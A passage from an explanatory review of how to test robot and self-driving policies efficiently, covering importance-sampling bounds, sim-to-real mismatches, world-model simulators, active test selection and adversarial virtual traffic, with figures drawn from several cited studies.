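where V is the measured variance of the weighted results and W_max is the cap on the weights. The bound holds for any number of trials and however badly the predictor performs.

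They tested it only in simulation. For a quadrotor drone that had to stay within a range of heights, the true failure rate was about 0.0137. A million guided trials gave an upper bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from a million random ones. The learned failure region missed some failures, but the bound was still valid. In a second test, of a car braking behind another, the guided bound also approached the true value faster than the random one.

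These systems fail in roughly one trial in 100, so a million random trials contain thousands of failures. The bound is much less useful for rare failures because its last term is at least 8.6/n at 95% confidence, even if the guided test produces no failures. A random test without failures gives an upper bound of 3/n. To show that a humanoid falls less than once in 110,000 trials, the guided test would need at least 950,000 trials, while a random test could do it with 330,000.

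A sharper formula could reduce the 8.6, but no method can get far below 3 without trusting the predictor. Sampling some situations more often means sampling others less often. If there is no limit on how the predictor might be wrong, those others could include a small group that always fails, and the guided test would reach it less often than random testing would. Any saving beyond the 3/p rule therefore depends on assuming that the predictor has not missed such a group. DeepMind needed 20 million random trials to show that its 15,000-trial estimates were accurate.

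Arief and colleagues make that belief an explicit assumption. Their method calculates an upper limit on the failure probability by treating every situation as a failure unless the test results rule it out. This works if danger only increases in known directions, so that when one situation is safe, every milder one is too. The assumption might hold for a car whose only variables are its speed and the gap ahead, but it seems unlikely to hold for a humanoid's pose, where bending a knee further can make a fall more or less likely. The method also requires a known distribution of inputs, which the paper takes to be a bell curve or something similar.

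*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reduces the need for real trials by adding many simulated ones, rather than by targeting hard situations. The simulated trials narrow the confidence interval. The few real trials are drawn at random from the operating distribution, so the interval can remain valid even if the simulator is inaccurate.

### Guided estimates on a physical robot

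He, Tian and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling on simulated and physical robots in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. Their simulated four-legged robot failed about once in 2,800 ordinary trials, so 120,000 random trials would have produced about 43 failures. When a learned predictor chose difficult terrain, about the same number of trials produced at least 681 failures. The predictor chose new terrain at every step, so each trial's importance weight was the product of its step weights. Such products can become very large, and the researchers warn that the gain in accuracy has to be measured rather than assumed.

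One experiment used 50 guided trials on a physical robot arm. The reported effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, was 12.44. It would have been 50 if all the weights were equal, so a few trials had most of the weight, and one failure in a heavily weighted trial could have changed the result considerably. The failure estimate may still be better than one from 12 random trials, because failures with small weights can provide a precise measurement of the hard part of the distribution.

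Their confidence intervals account for chance variation in the 50 trials but not for errors in the predictor. He and colleagues also use the same predictor to select training situations, decide when a specially trained policy should take over from the ordinary one, and choose the evaluation trials. This saves building a separate predictor for the evaluation. But if the predictor wrongly scores a situation as safe, the robot practices it less, the specially trained policy is less likely to take over there, and the evaluation seldom tests it.

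## Do failures found in simulation also occur in the real world?

Like a learned predictor, a simulator can miss failures, but it does so when the simulated world doesn't match the real one closely enough, since it runs the finished policy itself. The difference between the agent's behavior in simulation and in the real world is called the sim-to-real gap.

### False alarms and missed hazards

A simulator used to choose situations for real trials can be wrong in two ways. In a false alarm, the agent fails in simulation but succeeds in reality, which wastes a real trial. In a missed hazard, the agent succeeds in simulation but would fail in reality. The tester never tries that situation in a real trial, so the error stays hidden until the agent is in use.

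Suppose a tester simulates 10,000 situations. The real agent would fail in 10 of them, and the simulator flags 100, including 8 of those 10.

| | Fails for real | Succeeds for real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the simulator | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,898 | 9,900 |

Eight of the 100 real trials end in failure, whereas 100 trials chosen at random would produce 0.1 failures on average. Screening therefore uncovers 80 times as many failures per real trial, even though 92 of the 100 flags are false alarms and the simulated failure rate is ten times the real one.

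The two missed hazards are a bigger problem. If the developers fix the eight failures they found, the agent will pass every test they have but still fail in two situations out of 10,000. Testing another 100 of the 9,900 unflagged situations at random would have only a 2% chance of finding one of them. Flagging more situations would help if the agent narrowly passed those two in simulation, but not if the simulator leaves out whatever causes the failures, such as a slippery patch of floor, because those situations would then look as safe as any other.

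Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction for automated driving. In their view, false alarms may be tolerable, but missing a hazard in simulation can be catastrophic.

### A real car on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues tried this kind of screening with a real car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software. They built a detailed simulation of a test track in California, in which the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian stepped into the road, stopped partway and then walked on.

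Each test case specified how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they stopped. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so a car that broke this rule head-on was within about 40 centimetres of the pedestrian.

About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases broke the rule. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases to test on the track: two predicted failures, three marginal cases that passed in simulation but had settings close to those of failures, and two safe cases whose neighbours also passed. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road, and the car made 23 runs.

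| Case | Simulated minimum distance | Real minimum distance | Real runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Predicted failure 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
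| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs of predicted failures broke the rule, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the other 15 runs, one marginal run broke the rule and no safe run did. If the simulator's predictions were no better than chance, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time. But that calculation treats all 23 runs as independent, and many were repeats of the same case. Three of the seven cases produced an unsafe run, and the probability that both predicted failures would be among those three by chance is one in seven. The result is encouraging, but two predicted failures are too few to be conclusive.

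The simulator was much worse at predicting the distance in a single run. In one run of the third marginal case, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, although the simulated distance was 5.85 metres. That was the second-largest simulated distance of the seven cases, so a tester who ranked them by distance alone would have tested this one nearly last. Fremont and colleagues included it because its settings were close to settings that failed in simulation. Testing such cases can catch some hazards that the simulator misses, with few extra trials.

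The real runs also varied widely from one to the next, from 3 to 14 metres in the second marginal case, partly because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. The car's starting position also varied with errors in its satellite positioning, and Apollo ran on different hardware in the car and in the simulator.

To separate these causes from errors in the simulator, the team simulated some runs again using the timings recorded on the track. The largest mismatch between the real and simulated paths in each run was still 5 to 11 metres or seconds, whereas repeated simulations with identical settings differed by only 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the simulator was good enough to suggest tests but not to guarantee how the real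 car would behave.

The experiment gives little evidence about missed hazards, since the car made only five runs of safe cases. Five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure probability as high as 45%, and in one of them the car came within 30 centimetres of breaking the rule. More runs would have taken a lot of staff time. Eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment, and about 25 runs took another half a day.

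### Checking against recorded driving

Rebuilding every simulated failure on a track is slow. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes searching recordings of real driving for the same situation instead.

Suppose a car's vision system fails to detect a vehicle 4 to 10 metres ahead in a simulated scene. The tester writes a short program describing that kind of scene, including the vehicle's allowed distances and positions on the road. A search algorithm then goes through recordings in which people have labelled the position and type of every object, and picks out the moments whose labels match a scene the program could generate. The tester runs the vision system on the camera images or laser scans from those moments. If it fails again, the problem is real, and if it consistently succeeds, the simulated failure was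 probably caused by the artificial images.

This check takes almost no extra work once the labelled recordings exist, and it puts nobody at risk. But it covers only single moments. A recording cannot change in response to the car's actions, so it could not reproduce the most common problem on Fremont and colleagues' track, where Apollo switched back and forth between giving way to the pedestrian and driving on. The rarest situations may also be missing from the recordings. Because the search starts from failures already found in simulation, it can identify false alarms but can't find hazards that the simulation missed.

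### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Researchers working with robot arms have tried to predict failures without building a simulator at all. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, start from photographs taken by the robot's cameras in ordinary conditions. Their method works as follows:

1. An image-editing model changes one thing in each photograph, such as the colour of the lighting, or adds a person beside the table. Another model discards edits that do not match the instruction.
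2. The policy's own network processes each edited image, and the method measures how far the result lies from those for ordinary images.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the image counts as an anomaly. The threshold is the one at which the share of anomalies among ordinary images equals the policy's known failure rate.
4. The predicted success rate in the new condition is the share of edited images that are not anomalies.

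The team tested two imitation-trained policies that picked up objects about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. The team predicted each policy's success rate in 12 altered conditions, then ran at least 20 real trials per condition with each policy. The predictions were off by 10 percentage points on average for one policy and 19 for the other. With 20 trials, chance alone can produce an average error of about 9 points, so the 10-point error is about as low as this experiment could measure.

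The method also ranked the conditions fairly well. The rank correlation between its ordering and the real one was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, where 1 means the orderings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. It correctly predicted that changing the table's height would hurt performance far more than having a person stand nearby. In the real world, the new height cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference.

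These predictions are of averages and rankings, so a tester can use them to choose which conditions to test in real trials, but not to predict which trials will fail. The method also can't detect a change that leaves the image the same, such as swapping an object for a heavier one that looks identical.

### Video models as simulators

A world model can also replace the physics simulator. DreamTest's world model works with a compact description of the trial, but newer ones generate the video that the robot's cameras would record. The policy chooses the robot's next movement based on the generated images, and the model then generates the result.

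*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, tested this approach on a two-armed robot. The team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also ranked four changes to the scene by how much they hurt the best policy. Extra toys on the table did the least harm, a coloured cloth in the background did more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up did the most.

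The team then looked for individual unsafe acts by editing hazards into the starting images and watching what the robot did in the generated video. The robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside when told to close it. When the team rebuilt these scenes with real props, the real robot behaved the same way.

This is adversarial testing with a final check on the real robot. But the team gives only examples. It doesn't report how many predicted failures it tried to reproduce or how many it reproduced, so the results include neither a false-alarm rate nor a missed-hazard rate. Each generated trial lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

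Other video models make tasks too easy. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two of them with a small number of real trials, and policies did better in both models than in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes one way this can happen, in which the video shows a robot completing a task even though its grasp failed. Further training cut the average error in predicted success rates from 13 to 7 percentage points, though the correct answers came from a conventional simulator.

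*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined how policies fail as well as how often. It tested seven world models, again mostly against a conventional simulator. The models' estimates of how often a policy would choose the wrong action or carry out the right one badly were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Two runs of the conventional simulator differed by 6 points.

Zhang and colleagues' most worrying result for screening concerns small changes to a scene. They chose 60 pairs of similar scenes on which a policy's success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the world models predicted too small a change. For one policy, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to zero. Two models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement. A tester who relied on those four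 would have chosen the wrong bottle position for real trials.

### The same trial in simulation and reality

Measuring false alarms and missed hazards directly requires running the same policy from the same starting state in simulation and in the real world. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) did this with a low-cost robot arm. Five policies each attempted 45 arrangements of objects, once in simulation and once on the real arm. Four were trained networks, and the fifth was a language model that wrote code to control the arm and used one of the four networks for grasping.

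The simulator ranked the five policies in exactly the right order, but it overestimated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points. Hickok's counts also give the results for individual trials:

| | Failed for real | Succeeded for real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation | 89 | 10 | 99 |
| Succeeded in simulation | 57 | 69 | 126 |

Of the 99 failures found in simulation, 89 also occurred on the real arm, so false alarms were uncommon. But the simulator missed 57 of the 146 real failures, or 39%. There were nearly six times as many missed failures as false alarms, whereas chance alone would produce about equal numbers.

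One cause was a plastic bin that was much lighter in reality than in the simulator, so the real arm kept knocking it out of place. One policy put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated trials but only three of the nine real ones. Weighing the real bin could have revealed the problem, but more simulated trials would not have, because the simulated bin was always too heavy.

Screening could save few real trials here, because the policies failed in 65% of all real trials and in 90% of those that the simulator flagged. For a policy that rarely fails, it matters whether the remaining failures come from something the simulator models or from something it leaves out, like the bin, but Hickok's trials don't show which.

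Hickok's advice to treat simulated success rates as an upper limit on real ones is reasonable for that simulator but unsafe as a general rule. In *SimFoundry* (2026), a policy that always succeeded at stacking dishes on a real robot succeeded in only 34% of simulated trials, so every simulated failure was a false alarm. The SimFoundry simulator also ranked the policies well, so good rankings don't show whether a simulator tends to miss real failures or produce false alarms.

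Rankings of success may also be poor predictors of safety. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies on a simulated and a real robot arm, with 30 trials in each world for each of 12 combinations of policy and setting. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. With 30 trials per combination, the comparison could easily miss small differences between violation rates, but it doesn't support using the simulated rate as a measure of danger.

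However, some unsafe behaviour appeared both in simulation and on the real arm. In both, one policy knocked over an object before opening a drawer. A tester could have found this problem in the simulator, even though the simulator could not predict how often such failures would happen on the real arm.

### Testing the simulator

Before relying on a simulator, a tester can check whether it produces about the same failure rate as reality. Zhao and colleagues propose a formal version of this check. The tester chooses a tolerance ε and a small error probability α, and the simulator passes if

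probability that |simulated rate − real rate| < ε is greater than 1 − α

where both rates are estimates from a limited number of trials.

An example with invented figures for a self-driving car illustrates the test, counting a near-miss as a failure. There are 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The rates differ by 1.15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.88. The tester wants to be 95% confident that the difference is under 2 percentage points, but the confidence is only 83%, so the simulator fails the test.

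| | Simulated near-misses | Simulated rate | Confidence that the difference is under 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 45 of 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Twice as many simulated trials | 102 of 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 of 2,000 | 2.9% | just over 95% |

In this example, running more simulated trials helps mainly because the simulated rate happens to move closer to the real one. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25%, even an unlimited number of simulated trials would have raised the confidence to only about 85%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 real trials.

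The check provides very little information when the real trials contain no failures. Suppose the car has no near-misses in 500 real scenarios or in 2,000 simulated ones. Both estimated rates and the standard error are then zero, so the simulator passes. But by the 3/n rule, 500 trials without a failure only show that the real rate is below about 0.6%. If the car really fails once in 1,000 scenarios, it has a 61% chance of completing all 500 without a failure, and a simulator that can't reproduce any of its failures would then pass.

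A tolerance of 2 percentage points is also far too wide for such a car. One or two real failures in 500 trials would not change the result, since even a rate of 0.4% is well within 2 points of zero. To check the simulator usefully, the tester would need to know the real failure rate to within, say, half its value. For a rate of one in 1,000, that takes about 15,000 real trials, which would be enough to measure the rate without the simulator.

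A simulator can match the real failure rate and still find the wrong failures, as Zhao and colleagues point out. In the example with 10,000 situations, a simulator that flagged ten harmless situations would have the right failure rate but miss all ten real hazards.

Zhao and colleagues therefore put more weight on a failed check than on a passed one. A failed check is good evidence that the simulator is inaccurate or the real sample is unrepresentative. Before trusting a simulator that passes, they also want evidence that its physical models suit the task and that its developers built it carefully. They suggest using Bayesian methods to combine this evidence with the test results, but leave the details to future work.

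## How many real-world trials does careful selection save?

In tests on physical machines, the savings from careful selection have ranged from a fifth of the trials, for a robot arm at the University of Minnesota, to all but one in every 180,000, for a self-driving car at the University of Michigan. The two teams wanted to learn different things, and the Michigan figure also depends on simulated traffic.

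### Testing a robot arm from every start

Liao and colleagues at Minnesota first ran every trial they could to find the right answer, then tried to reach it with fewer trials. They tested π0, an off-the-shelf policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They trained it further on 120 to 160 human demonstrations per task, so it learned these tasks by imitation rather than from reward.

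The arm, a UR5e, had three tasks: pick up a blue block, set a cup upright, and take the lid off a pot and put a green block inside. The team varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid and used three table heights and three positions for the main camera. They excluded positions that the arm couldn't reach or where objects would overlap, which left 804 starting setups for each of the first two tasks and 723 for the third. The 2,331 trials took about a minute each, including scene setup, for a total of about 39 hours.

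The operator gave partial credit. In the block task, for example, the arm scored 0.5 for getting within 10 centimetres of the block, 1.5 for touching it and 2 for grasping it. These grades give far more information per trial than a pass-or-fail result.

### Choosing the trial with the most to learn from

The aim was a map of performance, meaning a prediction of the arm's score from every start. Active testing builds such a map as follows:

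1. Run the policy from 30 starts chosen at random.
2. Fit a model that predicts the score from any start and gives a margin of uncertainty.
3. For each untried start, calculate how much a trial there should reduce the model's uncertainty.
4. Run the policy from the start with the highest value, add the result to the data and return to step 2.
5. Stop when the budget runs out, which in this study was after 100 trials.

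Liao and colleagues compared several models and several rules for step 3. The best combination used four small neural networks, trained on the same results from different random starting values. The rule, called Bayesian active learning by disagreement, looks for starts where the networks disagree:

expected information = uncertainty of the combined prediction − average uncertainty of the separate predictions

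The table applies the rule to three invented starts, using pass-or-fail outcomes for simplicity. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

| Start | Failure probability according to the four networks | Average | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
| B | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| C | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 50% | 0.53 bits |

Someone searching for a failure would choose A, where the policy will almost certainly fail. Active testing chooses C, where the networks disagree, because a trial there will show which of them are wrong and change their predictions for similar starts too. The outcome at B is just as uncertain as at C, but the networks all predict that it depends on chance, so one more trial there would not show which of them are wrong.

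Liao and colleagues considered giving extra weight to starts with large losses, which would have made active testing more like a search for failures. They rejected this rule partly because it would concentrate the trials in the worst areas and leave the rest of the map poorly covered. They also rejected it because it needs a loss that compares the tested model's output with the true outcome, and a robot policy outputs movements rather than scores.

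The 30 random trials are necessary because the model starts with no data. DeepMind's predictors could learn from failures in the training log, but human demonstrations usually contain only successes. The tester therefore uses almost a third of the available trials before selection begins.

### What selection saved on the arm

Active testing typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100. Accuracy was measured by root mean square error, a typical gap between predicted and actual scores that gives large errors more weight. On a second measure, which also rewards the model for accurate estimates of its own uncertainty, active testing saved 50 to 65 trials. Its results also varied less between runs, which is useful because testers normally run an evaluation only once.

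Some of the second saving may come from the models rather than the choice of trials. The random tester always used a Gaussian process, which predicts similar scores for similar starts, while some of the active testers used neural networks. In the team's comparisons, one type of network did better than the Gaussian process on this second measure when both used the same selection rule.

Random testing was a strong baseline. At a minute per trial, testing all 804 starts of the block task takes over 13 hours. Running 100 randomly chosen trials and using a model to predict the rest takes an hour and 40 minutes, and active testing reduces that to between 60 and 80 minutes. Most of the time saved comes from using a model rather than from choosing the trials carefully. The model's predictions are only approximate, since the error levelled off above zero for every method.

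The team compared the two methods without operating the arm, by looking up the score of each selected trial in the 2,331 recorded results. This let them repeat each method many times and check it against the full set of results, but it left out the work of setting up the trials in the order they were selected.

The maps did show where the policy was weak. Object position affected the score most, camera position slightly less and table height least, though the team varied them by very different amounts (about 6 inches for the object, 2.5 feet for the camera and 1 inch for the table). The arm also did much worse at the lowest table height than at the highest, despite equal numbers of demonstrations at both.

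The hardest starts were less useful for further training than starts where the arm had been seen to fail. On part of the cup task, new demonstrations from the observed failures raised the arm's average score by 0.61 points out of 3. Demonstrations from starts where the model confidently predicted failure raised it by only 0.45, although the arm had scored lower from those starts.

### The cost of rearranging the scene

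A random tester can draw all 100 starts in advance and group them by table height and camera position. There are nine combinations, so the tester changes the setup only eight times. An active tester can't group the trials this way because each choice depends on the previous result. If the choices are spread evenly across the combinations, eight out of nine will require a new table height, a new camera position or both.

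An active tester who saves 30 trials, the middle of the reported range, runs 30 random trials and then 40 chosen ones. The random trials can be sorted, but the chosen ones add about 36 changes. If each change takes longer than 50 seconds, the 30-minute saving disappears. If each takes five minutes, active testing finishes about two and a half hours after random testing.

Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, include this cost in the choice of trials. They add up the cost of a test as

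total cost = cost of running each trial + cost of each switch between tasks

and then choose the trial with the highest value of

expected information / (λ × switching cost + 1)

where λ sets how much the tester cares about switching. As an example, a trial in the present scene might offer 0.30 bits and one in another scene 0.50 bits, with a switch that takes ten minutes. If λ is 0.1 per minute, the second trial scores 0.50/2, or 0.25, so the tester stays put.

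Anwar and colleagues replayed this rule on stored results from two evaluations of real robots and on a simulated benchmark. They wanted to predict how several policies would perform on dozens of tasks. Their model used each task's written description, so a result for picking up an apple could inform the prediction for picking up an orange.

Choosing trials for information clearly improved the estimates of average performance, often at a lower cost than random choice. It improved predictions of the full range of outcomes only slightly, and not on every dataset. Liao and colleagues, by contrast, found larger savings on the measure that includes uncertainty, so a tester with a new robot can't count on either result.

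Choosing a new combination of policy and task each time was part of the difficulty, because it caused more switches and made costs build up faster. On the real-robot data, it was generally better to choose a task and run every policy on it before moving on, as laboratories usually do. Anwar and colleagues suggest that planning several trials ahead could help. They also point out that their fixed cost per trial ignores the cleanup a failure can require, such as wiping up spilled milk.

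### A real car in virtual traffic

In 2023, a University of Michigan team reported much larger savings when measuring the crash rate of a self-driving car. Some of the tests took place at Mcity, the university's test facility for connected and autonomous vehicles.

The method starts with simulated traffic based on records of how people drive. Nearly all the virtual vehicles behave normally nearly all the time. When a collision is possible, a neural network sets the probability that one nearby vehicle does something dangerous, such as cutting in. The team then gives each crash an importance weight to correct for how often the network caused it.

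The team trained the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward designed to make the estimated crash rate vary as little as possible. Crashes are so rare that ordinary training would have consisted mostly of uneventful driving, so the team removed every moment when the other vehicles' actions didn't affect the risk of a crash. In the highway simulations, these moments made up more than 99% of all time steps.

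In one simulation, the car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway and crashed about once in 6.3 million runs. Measuring that rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, took 190 million runs in ordinary traffic but only 91,000 in the adversarial traffic, 2,100 times fewer. Across seven highway set-ups, the adversarial traffic reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of about 940 to 2,300.

The team then tested a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a 4-kilometre highway test track and Mcity's urban test streets. Testing reached the same precision after 156 tests on the highway and 117 in the city, compared with 25 million and 21 million for ordinary traffic, reductions of about 160,000-fold and 180,000-fold.

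The tests used a real car on a real track, with its computer, steering and brakes working normally, but all the other vehicles were virtual. A simulator sent their positions to the car by radio, so the tests covered the car's decisions and movements but not its ability to detect vehicles with its own cameras or laser scanner. Crashes with the virtual vehicles caused no damage.

Nobody drove the 25 million ordinary laps, which would have come to 100 million kilometres. The track tests also used simpler models of human driving than the main simulations because, the team explains, even adversarial traffic would have required about 10,000 laps without this change, too many for an academic group. The simpler models are probably a large part of why the track figures are so high, since a simulated test of the same length on a three-lane highway gave a gain of about 2,100-fold. That lower figure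 is a better guide to what the method can save. Because the traffic was simplified, the track crash rates also don't show how often the car would crash among real drivers.

The method underestimated the crash rate when the network was trained only on traffic it had generated itself. The team avoided this by training it on a fixed mixture of traffic, with a 1% chance of the dangerous manoeuvre at each critical moment.

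### Later tests with the same approach

*TeraSim* (2025) applied adversarial traffic to Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the software. About 6,000 simulated test runs took 936 hours on several 36-core servers and gave a crash rate of one every 240 miles. The simulator supplied perfect information about the surroundings, so these tests also left out perception.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, estimate that the driving software they tested crashes once every 330 miles in a simulation of Mcity, about 1,000 times the human rate. The software passed only 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills. The tests revealed that it could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly, a fault that its developers then fixed.

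The physical tests were much smaller. An earlier account of the project, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), describes several laps of Mcity in which the car drove among virtual traffic and crashed in various ways, consistent with the simulations. Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla on two of the basic skills, and it passed both. They say limited resources allowed them only to show that such tests are feasible, so these results neither confirm nor contradict the savings reported in 2023.

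The software crashes once every 330 miles, so adversarial traffic is hardly needed to find its first crash. About 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would measure its crash rate to within 30%. The same precision would take about 10 million miles for a car that crashed as rarely as a human driver.

### Why the savings differ so much

| Test | Aim | How often the agent fails | Reduction in trials |
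|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, Liao and colleagues | a map | often | 1.25 to 1.7-fold |
| DeepMind's simulated humanoid | a failure rate | 1 in 110,000 trials | 34-fold |
| The same humanoid | a first failure | 1 in 110,000 trials | 3,100-fold |
| Michigan's simulated car, 400 m of highway | a failure rate | 1 in 6.3 million trials | 2,100-fold |
| Michigan's real car, highway loop | a failure rate | about 1 in 800,000 trials | 160,000-fold |

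If a policy fails on a fraction p of random trials, random testing takes an average of 1/p trials to find the first failure. A search needs at least one trial, so it can reduce that number by at most a factor of 1/p. On one part of the table, the Minnesota arm averaged between 0.28 and 0.68 points out of 3 on the cup task, depending on the camera. A tester there would see a failure on almost any trial, so searching for the first one could save very few trials.

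The savings also depend on how well the tester can predict failures. The Minnesota model learned only from the results of the test. The Michigan team could use the vehicles' positions and speeds to work out when a collision was possible and which vehicle could cause it. Its adversary also acted throughout the trial, while DeepMind's chose only the starting pose and the rest was random. That may be one reason the gain in estimating a failure rate is much larger for the simulated car than for the humanoid.

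The savings also depend on the aim, and a map requires information about every region, including the safe ones. With 100 random trials, the arm's nine combinations of table height and camera get about 11 each on average, some more and some fewer. Giving every combination the same number would save only about 8% of the trials, if the results are equally variable everywhere.

Larger savings are possible only when the tester can skip trials whose results are predictable. If the arm always failed in six of the nine combinations, a tester who knew this could measure the other three equally well with a third of the trials. But the tester has to run some trials in those six to learn this, which reduces the saving.

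A good map can also miss a rare failure. If the model predicts the full 2 points for one start in the block task where the arm scores zero, the typical error over all 804 starts rises by at most 0.07 points. Active testing suits a developer who wants to know where a mediocre policy is weak, but if the policy almost never fails, a search aimed at failures is a better use of the trials.

### Making each trial cheaper instead

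A laboratory can also reduce the human work in each trial instead of the number of trials. Zhou and colleagues' AutoEval system automates both resetting and scoring, which cut the human time for a day's testing by more than 99%. No selection of trials on the Minnesota arm came close to that saving. AutoEval's results had a correlation of 0.94 with evaluations run by people, across six policies and five tasks.

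The automation takes some work to build. For each new task, someone operates the arm by hand to collect about 1,000 images of success and failure, which train the model that judges success, and about 100 demonstrations of how to put the scene back, which train the policy that resets it. Collecting the images takes under ten minutes, and the demonstrations take up to two hours. The system also keeps the arm inside a safe area, restarts motors that have stopped, and messages a person on call if an object falls out of reach.

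Zhou and colleagues assume that person takes half an hour to respond during the day and eight hours at night, which leaves about 19 useful hours in every 24. AutoEval reports only success or failure, so people also have to watch the recordings to learn how the robot failed. AutoEval can't change the camera angle, the lighting or the surface of the table, so it could not have run the Minnesota tests without more engineering. Robots that move around a room would be even harder to reset.

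Automation does little for very rare failures because the robot still has to run every trial. At AutoEval's pace of about 850 trials a day, an agent that fails once in 110,000 trials would take about four months to fail for the first time. With DeepMind's search, such an agent failed after about 33 trials in simulation.

A tester could in principle have an automated robot run only the selected trials, but this would require a reset policy that can put objects in exact positions. AutoEval's reset policy only returns them to somewhere in their normal range. The robot could keep resetting until a hard enough start came up, but DeepMind's search picked each humanoid pose from 10,000 candidates, and 10,000 resets would take far longer than the trial they were meant to save.

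AutoEval would also need to count trials differently. It discards and reruns any trial in which the arm hits the scene hard enough to stop a motor. This makes sense for comparing how well policies do a task, but a tester looking for dangerous behaviour would want to keep those trials.

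## When is it better to test ordinary situations?

The number of trials that selection saves doesn't measure how useful the failures found are, because some faults will cause many failures in use and others almost none. Zhao and colleagues take this point about faults from research on software reliability and argue that testing hard situations doesn't always make a system safer than testing ordinary ones does.

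E. Adams studied large IBM software systems and found that over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A tester could find and fix dozens of these without any user noticing.

This could mislead a robot developer. Suppose an agent has 21 faults, of which twenty each cause a failure once in 10 million trials and the other causes one in 10,000. Fixing all twenty rare faults would lower the overall failure probability by about 2%, while fixing the common one would lower it by about 98%, even though a report of the test would list it as only one fault.

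Rare faults matter more when each failure can kill someone. A car driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover about 1.1 billion miles in 5,000 years. Human drivers in the United States cause about 12 deaths over that distance. A fatal fault that occurred once every 5,000 years of driving would therefore add little to the risk, but a dozen such faults together would cause about as many deaths as human drivers do.

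### Finding faults and deciding on release

Software engineers use debug testing to find faults to fix, and acceptance testing to judge whether a finished system is good enough to release. Acceptance testing depends on how often each situation occurs in use, which debug testing typically leaves out. DeepMind's failure search is a form of debug testing, and its risk estimation is closer to acceptance testing.

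For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues compare driving ordinary miles with scenario testing, in which the tester picks types of situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out at a junction, and tries several examples of each. Scenario testing suits debugging, and driving ordinary miles suits deciding whether to accept the car, but either method can do both. Ordinary miles also reveal faults, and tend to reveal the most frequent ones first. Scenario tests can also give an overall failure probability if the tester multiplies each type's failure rate by its share of use and adds the results.

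Without those shares, it isn't obvious when to stop scenario testing. Passing every type of situation on a list doesn't show how often a car will crash. Little research has addressed this problem. According to Tang and colleagues, the typical study of automated driving generates critical scenarios to make the system fail, while Zhao and colleagues found that most statistical work on safety covers ordinary miles.

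Even when testers know what share of use each type of situation makes up, scenario tests can be a weak basis for releasing an agent. Suppose a tester divides all use into ten types of situation, runs 100 trials of each and sees no failures. If one type makes up half of all use, its 100 trials only show that the agent fails there less than 3% of the time, so the overall failure probability could be as high as 1.5%. If the tester instead ran 1,000 random trials and saw no failures, they would show that the overall probability was below 0.3%, a fifth of that limit.

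### A model with one fault

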